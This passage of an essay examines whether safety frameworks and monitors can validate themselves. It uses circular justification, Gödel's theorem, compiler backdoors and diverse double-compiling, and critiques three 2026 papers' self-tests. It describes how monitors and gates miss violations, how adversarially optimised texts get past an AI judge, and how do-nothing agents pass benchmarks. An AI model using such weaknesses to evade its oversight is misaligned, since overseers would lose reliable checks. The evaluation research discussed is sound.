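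Few real self-tests are completely no-lose, and Cohen concedes that the coloured-card test isn't either. If the colours had flickered, or a card had changed from red to green while I watched, I would have had reason to doubt my eyes. Nothing like that happened, so I have slightly more reason to trust them. But if red things always looked green to me, I would still have noticed nothing wrong. The coding team could likewise run its monitor twice on every log. This would expose a fault if the verdicts differed, but a monitor that misses every password containing a space could still give the same verdict both times.

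### White's probabilistic argument

In 2006 Roger White used probabilities to make a related point about the red table. A white table under a red lamp would certainly look red, so the table's looking red can't be evidence against that possibility, and if anything supports it. "The table is red" implies "this is not a white table under a red lamp", so I can't be more confident of the first than of the second. If I end up confident that the table is red, I must already have been confident, before I looked, that it wasn't a white table under a red lamp.

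Suppose Roxanne thinks there is a 10% chance that the needle on her car's fuel gauge is stuck at "full", and that otherwise the gauge works perfectly. The tank is full on half of all mornings. One morning she sees that the gauge reads "full", which had a probability of 55%. This reading raises her confidence that the tank is full from 50% to about 91%. But it also raises the probability that the needle is stuck from 10% to about 18%, and the probability that it is stuck while the tank isn't full from 5% to about 9%.

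So she can learn a good deal about the tank from one reading while becoming less sure of the gauge. The reading also can't make her more than 95% confident that the tank is full, because she was only 95% confident beforehand that the gauge wouldn't mislead her in this way. If the needle moves on later days, she learns from the gauge alone that it isn't stuck. The movement doesn't rule out that the gauge reads too high, because a gauge with that fault would move as well.

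White's argument is a problem for people who hold that perception justifies beliefs without any prior grounds for trusting it. One of them, James Pryor, has questioned whether ordinary probabilities are a good model of someone who has no evidence about the lamp. In *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, Jackson objects that White's version mixes in the lottery puzzle, which is why people hesitate to say they know that a lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds. Jackson wants to separate the two problems and ask whether the belief about the table or the one about the lighting has to come first.

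Both replies matter most for eyesight, which people use long before they have thought about how reliable it is. They matter less for instruments, because anyone can roughly estimate how often gauges stick or log scanners miss things, and White's arithmetic applies once there is an estimate.

### The case for allowing some circular support

Alston defends epistemically circular arguments, up to a point. His defence depends on the difference between *being* justified in a belief and *showing* that one is. Suppose a person who believes there is a tree in front of her, because that is how it looks, is justified as long as she has no strong reason to think otherwise. Then she doesn't first need to be justified in believing that her eyes are reliable. Her premises about goldfinches and trees are justified, and the track record she builds from them can justify the belief that her eyes are reliable,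 even if she had no grounds for it before.

Alston answers those who insist that she also needs a justified belief that her eyes are reliable by arguing that the demand never ends. If the look of the tree isn't enough without a belief that such looks are reliable, he argues, then the look and that belief together shouldn't be enough without a further belief that the combination is reliable. Since we have to stop somewhere, he sees no reason not to stop at the look of the tree.

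James Van Cleve took a similar position in 2003. According to Titelbaum, he argues that any theory that rules out bootstrapping is open to scepticism. Given that choice, many people would rather accept Roxanne's bootstrapping than give up all knowledge of the physical world. Titelbaum can accept some of this, but he finds no-lose investigations harder to tolerate than bootstrapping itself.

Alston concludes only that a source's track record justifies belief in the source if the source is one that justifies beliefs. A person who consults a crystal ball about its own accuracy can make the same argument, and Alston's account gives her no way to tell how her case differs from that of someone using his eyes. Alston himself calls the ambition to show that every step is justified, with nothing taken on trust, "a pipe dream", and says the attempt soon falls into plain logical circularity.

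He also concedes, more importantly for safety frameworks, that an epistemically circular argument can't rationally persuade someone who doubts the source, because that person has no reason to accept the premises. It can, however, lead someone who already relies on the source in practice to accept explicitly that it is reliable.

Michael Bergmann defends epistemic circularity by calling it malignant only when the person already doubts the source, or ought to, and benign otherwise. As Reed summarises him in *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann grants that circular beliefs can't answer a person's doubts about her own faculties, but replies that people don't usually have such doubts.

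Not everyone accepts even the benign cases. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure*, argues that the premises of a circular argument don't pass their justification on to the conclusion, and that the reliabilist defences fail. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* finds further limits on the usefulness of such arguments, and concludes that Alston's position has more serious drawbacks than he realised.

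*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* offers a useful middle position. It is foolish to confirm a crystal ball by consulting it, and dogmatic to believe that a witness is reliable only because he says so. But a witness who testifies at length and in detail gives a critical listener material to judge him by, since he may contradict himself or confuse his dates. This is probably the best case for a self-test of a safety framework. A reader can find contradictions in a month of detailed logs without consulting anything else, but not in a single line that reads "0 violations". Such a test can only reveal faults that produce contradictions, so it would not detect logs that were false but consistent.

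### A theory that proves its own consistency

Mathematicians have an exact version of the question. In the early twentieth century David Hilbert hoped to secure mathematics by proving, with methods nobody doubted, that its axioms would never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a large class of theories can't prove that their own axioms are free of contradiction.

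A formal theory here is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements, and a theory *proves* whatever one can derive in this way. The theorem applies to a theory *T* under these conditions:

- *T* is consistent, meaning that no one can derive both a statement and its denial.
- A computer program could list *T*'s axioms.
- *T* contains a certain amount of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, is more than enough.
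- The statement of *T*'s consistency uses a standard definition of "provable in *T*".

The last condition needs explaining. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that a statement about proofs becomes a statement about numbers. "*T* is consistent" becomes "no number is the code of a proof in *T* that 0 = 1". The definition of provability must meet three requirements. First, if *T* proves a statement, then *T* proves that the statement is provable. Second, *T* proves that whatever follows from provable statements by the basic rule of inference is also provable. Third, *T* proves that it meets the first requirement. When all the conditions hold, *T* does not prove its own consistency.

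The proof uses a sentence *G* that is equivalent, within *T*, to "*G* is not provable in *T*". If *T* proved *G*, it would also prove that *G* is provable, which contradicts *G*. So if *T* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*. This argument is elementary enough to formalize in *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* is consistent, then *G* is not provable", which amounts to "if *T* is consistent, then *G*". If *T* also proved its own consistency, it would prove *G*, which a consistent *T* can't do.

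Even a proof in *T* of *T*'s consistency would give someone who doubted *T* no reason to feel better. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The doubter would therefore expect such a proof to exist if her fears were correct. By Gödel's theorem, if *T* meets the other conditions, such a proof would show that *T* is inconsistent.

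The doubter's point doesn't depend on the theorem. Dan Willard constructed weak systems of arithmetic that can prove their own consistency. The theorem doesn't apply to them because they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. But such a proof shouldn't reassure anyone who doubts the system, because it uses the system's own axioms.

A consistency proof from outside a system can be informative, but it depends on its own assumptions. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent. He used very modest arithmetic plus one principle that Peano arithmetic can't prove, a form of induction along an infinite ordering much longer than that of the whole numbers. A sceptic about arithmetic has to decide whether to trust that principle. Most mathematicians do trust it, and they can learn from the proof why arithmetic is consistent.

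Consistency also does not guarantee truth. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", even though that axiom is false.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler is a program that translates the source code that people write and read into the binary code that a machine runs. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so an older compiler has to compile each new version. Programmers also call this bootstrapping, but they don't mean it as a criticism.

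GCC, a widely used free compiler, normally builds itself in three stages:

1. An existing compiler translates GCC's source code. The result is the stage 1 compiler.
2. The stage 1 compiler translates the same source code. The result is stage 2.
3. The stage 2 compiler translates the same source code again. The result is stage 3.

The build then compares stage 2 with stage 3. It leaves out stage 1 because the existing compiler, which produced it, may generate quite different binary code, perhaps with less attention to speed. But stages 1 and 2 come from the same source code, so if both were compiled correctly, they should produce the same output from the same input. Given GCC's source code, stage 1 produces stage 2 and stage 2 produces stage 3, so stages 2 and 3 should match bit for bit.

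This test is much better than Roxanne's because it can fail. A mismatch could occur because the existing compiler mistranslated something, or because GCC has a fault that makes its output depend on whatever was in the computer's memory. A match shows that the compiler reproduces itself when it translates its own source code.

A match between stages 2 and 3 does not show that the compiler is correct. If the source code contains a mistake about dividing negative numbers, but the compiler never divides negative numbers while it runs, both stages will contain the mistake and still match exactly. The comparison checks only whether two products of the same source code agree.

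A fault can also survive without appearing in the current source code, because every build starts from an existing binary that can pass the fault to the next one. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described how a compiler could pass a hidden, harmful change to its successors this way. Reading the source code or rebuilding the compiler with itself may not reveal the change. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't entirely create themselves.

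### Bringing in a second compiler

David Wheeler developed a test for this situation, *diverse double-compiling*, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It needs the compiler under suspicion, that compiler's source code, and a second compiler from elsewhere. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, it works like this:

1. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler, which should behave as the source code specifies.
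2. That new compiler translates the same source code again.
3. The tester compares the outcome of step 2, bit for bit, with the suspect binary.

The binary from step 1 will look nothing like the suspect one, since a different compiler made it. The binary from step 2 should be identical to the suspect one, for the same reason that GCC's last two stages match. If the suspect compiler contains something that isn't in its source code, the binary from step 2 should lack it, and the comparison should fail.

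A match shows that the suspect binary corresponds to its source code, provided that several things are true:

- The second compiler translates this particular source code correctly and doesn't add the same hidden change.
- The source code doesn't rely on features of the language that the two compilers interpret differently.
- The compiler gives the same output every time it receives the same input.
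- The computer and the other tools used for the test don't tamper with the files.

Under the first assumption, the second compiler can be slow and full of faults, as long as the faults don't affect this one translation. But if both compilers carry the same hidden change, the test will still pass. A tester who is unsure can repeat the test with a third compiler. To go undetected, an attacker would then have to have corrupted all three in the same way.

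Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the small Tiny C Compiler and GCC. For GCC, he used Intel's compiler as the second compiler. In the Tiny C trial, the files did not match at first. He traced the differences to ordinary defects in how the compiler handled certain numbers and found no sign of sabotage. A mismatch therefore warrants investigation but does not by itself prove an attack.

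The mistake about dividing negative numbers would also pass this test. Diverse double-compiling shows that the binary matches its source code, but somebody still has to read the source code. This is still a considerable gain, because people can read source code, while reading a large binary is close to hopeless.

### What carries over to safety frameworks

A team that publishes a self-test is usually addressing people who don't yet trust the framework. Bergmann's defence doesn't help such a team, because he defends circular support only where nobody has doubts. The manager in the running example started at 50%, so she has doubts, and by Alston's own account a circular argument can't rationally remove them. The programmers who already rely on the monitor every day needed the test least, though the monitor's record may help them put their confidence into words.

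The team can check its monitor against independent evidence, whereas someone who questions all of perception has none to use. For example, a programmer can read 50 logs by hand or count the files that customers reported missing. She relies on her eyesight and memory, which she can't check without circularity, but this is acceptable because the manager doesn't doubt them, and an argument only has to avoid relying on what its audience doubts.

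As the comparison with compilers shows, applying a method to itself can expose errors if the test is able to fail. When the team runs its 12 rules over the monitor's own code, it may find a rule that the monitor breaks, or two rules that no program could obey together. These correspond to a mismatch between stages in the compiler test. But if the rules omit something, such as sending customer data to an outside service, the agent, the monitor and the monitor's code can all pass. A missing rule is like the mistake about negative numbers, which is in the source and therefore in everything made from it.

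The team could also try a rough counterpart of Wheeler's method. It would give the 12 written rules to programmers who have never seen its monitor, ask them to write a second one, and run both on the same 300 logs. If the first monitor reports no violations and the second reports nine, somebody has to read the nine logs. If the two agree, it becomes more likely that the first monitor applies the rules correctly, though less so if both sets of programmers are prone to the same errors. Agreement would not show whether obeying the rules prevents damage.

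The counterpart is rough because English lacks the fairly exact rules of interpretation that a programming language has. Two honest teams will disagree about whether a temporary file is "outside the task's folder". Wheeler can require two files to match bit for bit, but a safety team has to decide how much disagreement to attribute to honest differences in interpretation. These disagreements may be the most useful result, since each one shows a rule that the agent could also read in more than one way.

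Gödel's theorem is the least applicable here. It concerns formal theories that contain arithmetic, and a set of 12 rules for a coding agent is not such a theory. It doesn't imply that a safety framework can't be shown to work, or that every framework needs a larger one above it. Even in mathematics, it doesn't rule out proving a theory's consistency from outside that theory. An ineffective framework can pass its own test, just as an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency. That parallel does apply, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

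## Three published frameworks and what their authors' own tests showed

Three papers from 2026 describe their tests in enough detail for a reader to judge how much each result proves. Tetteh and colleagues applied a hazard analysis method to the AI tool that carries it out. Hadley took a set of rules for admitting text to a repository and applied them to the repositories that contain the rules. In *AspisAI*, Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues built a program that checks whether organisations comply with security standards and tested it on a company they had invented. This last test isn't strictly self-application, but it raises the same problem because the same people wrote the test and its answer key.

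Each paper reports a perfect score and adds further checks, many of them negative controls or ablations. A *negative control* is a case in which the test should find nothing, included to see whether it flags something anyway. An *ablation* is a rerun with one component removed to see whether the result depended on it. For the coding team, logs that a person has read and found clean would be a negative control for the monitor, and a month without the 12 rules would be an ablation.

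Some benchmarks give credit to systems that do nothing or always give the same answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test for customer service agents. The right response to some requests is to refuse them, and τ-bench counts those tasks as passed if the booking database hasn't changed. *AgentStripes* (2026) cites an audit of agent-safety benchmarks in which a baseline that always gave the positive answer outranked several real models on one benchmark. Some researchers now design their tests to catch such systems. In *CONFIRM* (2026), 150 of the 489 test claims about brain imaging contain deliberate flaws of method, so any system that endorses one of them has made a mistake.

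### STPA and the tool that analyses itself

STPA, short for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method for working out how a system could cause harm even if every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give practical directions for it, and engineers in any industry can now follow SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out four steps. For a car's automatic emergency brake, they might go like this:

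1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death, and the hazards that lead to them, such as a car approaching a person too fast to stop.
2. **Model the control structure.** They draw what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. Here a computer commands the brakes and receives camera images.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** They look for commands that would lead to a hazard in some situation.
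4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They ask how each of those could come about, for instance through a dirty lens.

The third step, as described in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), uses a fixed checklist. For every command, analysts ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time. For example, the brake could fail to engage for a pedestrian, engage on a clear motorway, engage too late or release too soon. Analysts then write a safety constraint for each unsafe action, which is a requirement that would prevent it.

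This is slow work, and several groups have handed parts of it to language models. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a tool, built by Tetteh and colleagues, in which a model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates four blanks for every command, one per type of unsafe action, and the model has to fill each blank or explain why it doesn't apply. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording and unverified standards. The tool won't turn an analysis that fails them into a PDF or an email unless an engineer overrides the block in writing.

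Such a tool can also cause harm, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. Tetteh and colleagues therefore ran STPA on AI-assisted safety tools as a class and turned the results into what they call a constitution, a list of instructions for the model. It has 21 tool principles about how to write an analysis and eight governance principles about the system around the model, such as logging every call and recording which version of the model ran.

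They then gave the tool a 227-word description of its own design to test whether it would arrive at these principles by analysing itself. A scanner searched the resulting hazards, unsafe actions and constraints for word patterns that the authors had linked to each principle, and counted a principle as recovered if either model in a pair produced a match. The strong pair, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 18 of the 21 tool principles and all eight governance principles. The weak pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, recovered 12 tool principles and three governance principles.

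Tetteh and colleagues conclude from this that the constitution is "derived, not asserted", and that the model's ability, rather than the wording of the principles, limits recovery. The paper's other runs make both conclusions doubtful.

| System analysed | Models | Governance principles in the prompt | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool itself | Strong pair | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| The tool itself | Weak pair | Yes | 3 of 8 |
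| The tool itself | Weak pair | No (empty constitution) | 6 of 8 |
| The tool itself, described in 490 words | Weak pair | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| A code review assistant | Strong pair | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| A car brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system | Weak pair | Yes | 0 of 8 for each |
| The tool itself | Strong pair | No | Not reported |

### The answers were in the prompt

Each recovery run began by inserting the full constitution into the model's instructions. Seven of the eight governance principles tell the model to raise the problem they address. For example, the principle for the step where the tool compares findings from different models tells the model to report an unsafe action in which near-duplicate findings are "double-counted or dropped" because the matching was purely lexical. The strong pair's list of hazards then includes findings that are "double-counted or dropped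 due to lexical-only matching".

The code review assistant was meant to address the worry that the principles fit only the authors' own tool. The strong pair recovered all eight principles from its description, which never mentions logging, version records or malicious instructions hidden in the input. But the prompt mentions all three. One constraint that the paper quotes as emerging from the analysis requires the assistant to treat outside code changes as "untrusted DATA", with the same capitals as the prompt.

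A model that could derive the principles for itself and one that could only follow instructions carefully would both probably score eight out of eight under these conditions. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore close to 1, so the headline result is almost no evidence that any model derived the principles. The weak pair's score of three may just reflect how badly it handles a long list of instructions. When Tetteh and colleagues gave it the eight governance principles alone, it recovered six, and they suggest that the longer list had split its attention.

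In an ablation with the weak pair, Tetteh and colleagues removed the principles from the prompt. The empty constitution surfaced six of the eight governance principles, while the full one surfaced three. Over three repeats, the averages were 4.7 and 3.0. That gap is too small, given how much the results vary, to conclude that the constitution suppressed anything, but there is no sign that it helped.

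The authors read this as support for their view that the hazards are built into any AI tool and that a capable model will find them whether or not somebody lists them. That is a reasonable reading, and it makes the six out of eight from an empty prompt much better evidence for derivation than the eight out of eight from a full one. The empty-prompt result still isn't perfectly clean evidence, because the authors also wrote the description of the tool, which names some of the safeguards that the principles require.

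Neither the main text nor the appendices report the strong pair's score with an empty prompt. It might well be eight out of eight, given the weak pair's results. Testing this would have been cheap, since the entire study cost tens of dollars in model fees. One appendix describes the strong pair's analysis as the one "used to derive the constitution", although that constitution was already in the prompt.

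Another appendix presents self-derivation as a loop that starts with a constitution and adds whatever governance principles the analysis finds, until it finds none missing. Tetteh and colleagues treat the result of eight out of eight as the sign that the loop has finished. However, the scanner searches only for the eight known principles, and the full constitution contains all of them, so no output could have revealed a missing one. The weak pair's three out of eight meets the stopping condition equally well. This is close to Titelbaum's no-lose investigation. Tetteh and colleagues concede that a finer instrument or a more capable model could find principles outside the current set.

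Some other perfect scores in the paper were also guaranteed. In one self-analysis, all 156 unsafe actions had a linked hazard and a constraint because the program creates those links automatically. The paper acknowledges this and directs readers to two figures that could have been worse: the analysis used all 15 of its hazards, and 118 of its 156 constraints cited a verifiable reference.

### What the hardware controls can rule out

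The three hardware systems are the paper's negative controls. A car brake contains no language model, so an analysis of one shouldn't mention unlogged model calls. With the full constitution in the prompt, the weak pair scored zero on all three, so the scanner doesn't flag every long safety document.

It doesn't rule out that the prompt supplied the answers. A model told to raise problems with voting between models can easily do so when the system has a voting step, but has nothing to apply the instruction to when the system is a brake. Only an ablation on the same system can distinguish the two explanations.

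The comparison also sets zeros from the weak pair against eights from the strong pair. Other results in the paper allow a fairer comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 alone recovered all eight principles from the tool, and averaged 0.7 on the brake, 0.3 on the drone and 3.7 on the infusion pump. The gap remains, but for the pump it is only a little over half the headline figure. Some of the pump's hits may even be legitimate, because a pump keeps treatment records that somebody could lose or alter. If so, the pump was never a good negative control.

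### Longer descriptions, a vanished result and the held-out probes

Tetteh and colleagues tested how much the wording of the description mattered by writing 66-word and 490-word versions without changing the tool's components. The scanner matched four governance principles for the short version and all eight for the long one, compared with three for the original. Longer descriptions produce longer analyses, which give the scanner more text to match.

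The weak pair had scored exactly three in each of three runs on the original description, but with extra detail it matched the strong pair's score. This fits poorly with the claim that the model's ability limited recovery. The authors conclude only that coverage depends partly on volume and that nobody should lengthen the prompt to maximise coverage.

They also disclose that a favorable early result did not hold up. In a run with randomness left on in the models, coverage rose as the constitution grew stronger and reached all eight only with the full version. When they repeated the comparison with fixed settings, the rise disappeared, and they revised the paper's claims to reflect that.

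The absolute counts are unreliable in any case. Under the full constitution, the scanner found three of the governance principles in the weak pair's analyses, but GPT-4o found none when it judged the same analyses. Across 270 judgements, the two methods agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The paper's most persuasive evidence comes from a different experiment. The authors wrote 20 short requests designed to tempt the tool into unsafe behaviour, such as inventing a citation or giving an overconfident verdict. They hadn't used these requests when writing the principles. They ran each request three times under each of five versions of the constitution. Each of the 300 responses received 0, 1 or 2 points for safety.

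The average score rose from 1.03 with no constitution to 1.85 with the 21 tool principles, and the share of fully safe responses rose from 10% to 80%. A difference this consistent across 20 probes would arise by chance about four times in 10,000. The test also included a good placebo, a general 58-clause constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The average with it was 1.05, so adding a long list of well-meant instructions wasn't enough to produce the improvement.

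This comparison could have come out against the tool principles, so it is a proper test of whether they change what the model writes. It is harder to say whether the change amounts to safety. The same authors wrote the principles, the probes and the scoring rubric, and the paper doesn't say who or what did the grading. The principles forbid invented standards and the probes check for them, so a high score mainly shows that the model conformed to the principles on new examples.

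The eight governance principles, which the self-analysis was meant to justify, added nothing measurable to the probe scores. Tetteh and colleagues expected this, because single questions don't test logs or export checks. But it means the tool's most impressive self-test and its most impressive practical result concern different parts of the constitution.

No practising safety engineer has scored the analyses or the probes. The authors call such a review the most important validation still to be done, and ask readers to treat the coverage figures as "internally consistent rather than externally validated". A few engineers could run STPA on the tool without seeing the constitution. If the hazards they identified matched the eight principles, that would be much better evidence than any number of matches from a model that had read the principles.

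### A framework that passed its own checks

Hadley's framework, CANONIC, checks a folder of documents as a compiler checks a program. A folder is valid if it has a file of rules, a file of definitions and a description, if it names a parent folder in a chain that ends at the root, and if the definitions cover every term used in either file. A claim must also cite an entry in the project's version history, dated within a declared period. At the end of January 2026, the project had 20 such folders, and all passed.

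Hadley writes that a folder passing its own validators is no more evidence that the rules keep bad content out than a program compiling is evidence that it is correct. He lists ways to cheat, such as defining a term in a circle, or writing an invented finding into the version history and then citing it.

In June 2026 he added a benchmark to test whether passing is related to truth. It measures the correlation, from -1 to 1, between each gate's decision to accept or reject a text and a separate label. A correlation of 0 means the decision carries no information about the label. One of the rival gates was a language model used to assess whether each text was sound.

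| Test set | Texts | CANONIC's structural rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic synthetic text | 480 | -0.01 | 0.87 |
| Text from the framework's own domain | 124 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Real articles, including retracted and content-farm ones | 47 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

So the structural rules were no help in judging whether a text was reliable. The model judge did very well on generic material but failed almost completely on text about CANONIC itself, where it had no background knowledge and couldn't distinguish real content from invented content. Testing the judge only on generic text would have made it seem trustworthy on CANONIC text too.

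The checks did even worse on text written to deceive. The structural rules accepted 98% of 62 adversarial texts. The model judge's catch rate fell from 88% to 48% once the attacker optimised against it, and 37% of the bad texts got past both the rules and the judge.

Another gate searched a collection of documents for support for each claim. On CANONIC's own domain, it first scored a perfect correlation of 1.0, but the claims under test were still in the collection, so the gate was using each claim as support for itself. When each claim was removed before its own test, the correlation fell to 0.41, and the gate rejected 72% of the true claims because nothing else in the collection supported them.

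The benchmark results led Hadley to withdraw a claim from an earlier version of the work, that the three structural rules made worthless AI text inadmissible. He now concludes that the framework makes content *accountable*, because every claim, even a false one, can be traced to a definition and a dated record.

### How independent the benchmark was

Hadley designed, ran and reported the benchmark. He took some real steps to make the test more independent. He rebuilt the validators from the published rules, and the models he used to write the adversarial texts came from a different family than the one that had helped write the framework.

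The labels are a weaker point. A panel of three models, from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, assigned them from the prose alone. Anthropic's Claude had helped build the framework, and the project began in a conversation with OpenAI's ChatGPT, so two of the three model families had helped make what they were judging. Yet the paper says at one point that the judges and attackers came from a different family than the framework's author.

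The panel's members agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.91), but models can share mistakes. The panel flagged none of the real abstracts that journals had retracted for fraud. The fault in those papers was in the data, and the writing looked like ordinary science. For the synthetic texts, the benchmark's truth labels are therefore closer to a measure of how sound a text appears to language models. The model judge's 0.87 may partly measure its agreement with similar models.

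None of this does much to support the structural rules. Hadley had reason to want a result that made his framework look good, so the correlation of -0.01 he reported is more credible than a flattering one from the same setup would have been. But the result may follow from how he built the test, which he describes as a balanced two-by-two design of 480 texts. If that means he gave citations and definitions to equal shares of the good and the bad texts, the correlation was bound to come out near zero. It would then show that a false text can satisfy the rules as easily as a true one, but not how often that happens in ordinary use. That is still enough reason to withdraw the claim of inadmissibility.

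The paper also contradicts itself about preregistration, which means fixing a study's plan before collecting results. The evaluation section calls the benchmark preregistered and names a file "fixed before any run", but the section on availability of materials says "Not pre-registered" and describes the work as a methodology paper. The second statement may be left over from an earlier version, since Hadley didn't add the benchmark until the fourth. The file's date in the public record could show which statement is correct.

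The manuscript contains both statements, yet the framework's own verdict on it is PASS. It also still contains a sentence from the old argument, which says the validators reject anything that would otherwise be worthless AI text. The rules check that terms have definitions and claims have sources, and two incompatible sentences can meet both requirements.

### A test whose author wrote the answers

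AspisAI turns 26 requirements from four sources, including the EU's data protection law and the ISO/IEC 27001 security standard, into rules that a program can apply. Each rule is a list of conditions, and an organisation is compliant if its evidence meets all of them, partially compliant if it meets some and non-compliant if it meets none. For example, one rule requires encryption of stored data, encryption of transmitted data and coverage of at least 95%. If an organisation meets both encryption conditions but has coverage of only 85%, the program returns "partial" and names the condition that failed.

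Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues tried this on NorthGrid, a fictional electricity company with three gaps planted in its evidence. The program gave the expected answer in all 11 cases and found every gap.

One author wrote the rules, the evidence and the expected answers. If that person sets the threshold at 95, writes 85 in the evidence and writes "partial" in the answer key, the program can go wrong only by comparing the two numbers incorrectly. The test usefully showed that it compares them correctly, but couldn't reveal that 95 was the wrong threshold or that coverage was the wrong thing to ask about. The paper acknowledges this, describing the controlled results as evidence of functional correctness and internal consistency and warning that criteria written by the designer risk "a benchmark that cannot fail".

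The authors then attacked the program with inputs it hadn't been designed for, and found two defects. In numerical comparisons, it treats missing evidence the same as bad evidence, so a company that sends no encryption figure gets the same result as one that sends a poor figure. It also accepts whatever the company declares, so a company that encrypts 40% of its data but writes 95 on the form is rated compliant.

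More cases like the original 11 would never have exposed the second defect, because NorthGrid doesn't exist and so its declared figures couldn't be false. After the probes, Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues limited their claim to *declared* compliance and said the probes' success showed the main evaluation hadn't been adversarial enough.

They also made two comparisons with material they hadn't written. Of seven links that AspisAI draws between standards, four exactly matched NIST's official references, and the other three led to a different control in the same family. The authors count those three as divergences rather than errors, which is their own judgment. They also ran the program on real security data about Prometheus, an open-source project. It rated eight of ten controls as compliant and reported two gaps: unresolved vulnerabilities in dependencies and unsigned releases. This shows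 that the program can process evidence from a real project, but not that its ten decisions were right, because the paper reports no auditor's verdict to compare them with.

The paper's ablation is less useful than it looks. The program produced eight groups of links between standards with the linking layer in place and none with it removed. This result was almost inevitable, because the layer's function is to create those links. An ablation is informative only if it measures something other than whether the removed part is present. Comparing the time auditors need with and without the layer would have met that condition, as does measuring the tool principles' effect on probe scores.

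### Which checks changed the conclusion

| | The authors' own test | What it supported | The check that changed the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and colleagues | 8 of 8 governance principles recovered | The tool runs on itself, and a strong model repeats what its prompt tells it to raise | Emptying the prompt and lengthening the description |
| Hadley | All 20 folders pass | The folders conform to the framework's rules | Comparing the rules' verdicts with separate labels |
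| Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues | 11 of 11 decisions and 3 of 3 gaps correct | The program applies its rules as written | Probes from outside the intended inputs |

In all three cases, the people who built the framework also ran the test that weakened their claim, and two of the three teams changed their conclusions as a result. They didn't need an outsider for this, only a test that could contradict them. Tetteh and colleagues dropped the claim that a stronger constitution raises coverage, but their abstract still presents the eight out of eight result as proof of derivation. An outside reviewer would probably have asked for the missing run before accepting that sentence. Such reviewers seem to be rare. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 published descriptions of agent systems and found only four that clearly showed an independent validator.

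A check that finds nothing also needs testing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of the simulated tools in agent benchmarks, reports an experiment that found nothing. The result couldn't show whether a defect was unreachable by any sequence of actions or whether the benchmark's model solutions had happened to miss it. The auditors therefore built sequences by hand that would reach the defects, as a *positive control*. AspisAI's three planted gaps served the same purpose to a limited extent.

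*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a control system that also governs the agents it uses internally, with the same permissions and kill switch. The paper states that this is no evidence that the controls are correct, because "a flawed mechanism applied to oneself is still flawed". That is the right default when a self-test reports only a pass, but it gives too little credit to self-tests designed so that the system could fail.

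Effort doesn't explain why published self-tests leave out such controls for software, since an empty prompt takes only one more run. Checks that need people take more work. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of humans and AI systems, recommends slipping known errors into the work to measure how many the reviewers catch, but says this may be among the first practices a team drops under pressure. Most of the controls still missing from the three papers also need people: safety engineers who haven't read the eight principles, subject experts to label Hadley's texts, and an auditor to visit a real company and check whether its 95% is true.

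## Testing only on the system the framework was designed for

Suppose engineers who had never seen the coding team's 12 rules planted realistic breaches, and an auditor counted the damaged files and found that the rules halved the damage. The team's manager would then have good evidence that the rules work for this agent on this code base. The evidence would be much weaker for a manager at another company, because the team designed the rules for one system and tested them only on that system.

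### Why fitted data give too good a score

Suppose the team wrote its 12 rules after reading reports of 40 past incidents, and then checked that the rules would have stopped most of them. This check overstates how well the rules will do on new incidents. Statisticians can calculate the overstatement exactly in a simpler case, linear regression, where someone adjusts the numbers in a formula to match observed outcomes as closely as possible.

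Let *p* be the number of adjustable parameters, *n* the number of observations and *s²* the variance of the noise, the random part of each outcome that no formula could predict. The expected squared error per observation is

*s²(1 − p/n)* on the data used for fitting, and

*s²(1 + p/n)* on fresh outcomes at the same inputs.

With *p* = 12, *n* = 40 and *s²* = 1, the two figures are 0.70 and 1.30. Someone who knew the true relationship exactly would have an expected error of 1.00, so the fitted formula looks better on the old data than the true formula would. Each parameter lets the formula fit some of the noise along with the real pattern. Fitting the noise, called *overfitting*, lowers the error on the old data but raises it on new data, where the noise is different. With 40 parameters for 40 observations, the error would be zero on the old data and 2.00 on the new.

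These formulas assume that the model can express the true relationship, and that the noise is independent and equally large everywhere. They also keep the inputs the same, which lowers the expected error. If the inputs are new draws from the same normal distribution, centred on zero, the expected error rises from 1.30 to about 1.44. If the new inputs vary twice as widely as the old ones, it rises to about 2.78, even though the true relationship hasn't changed. If the relationship itself is different, the error could be any size.

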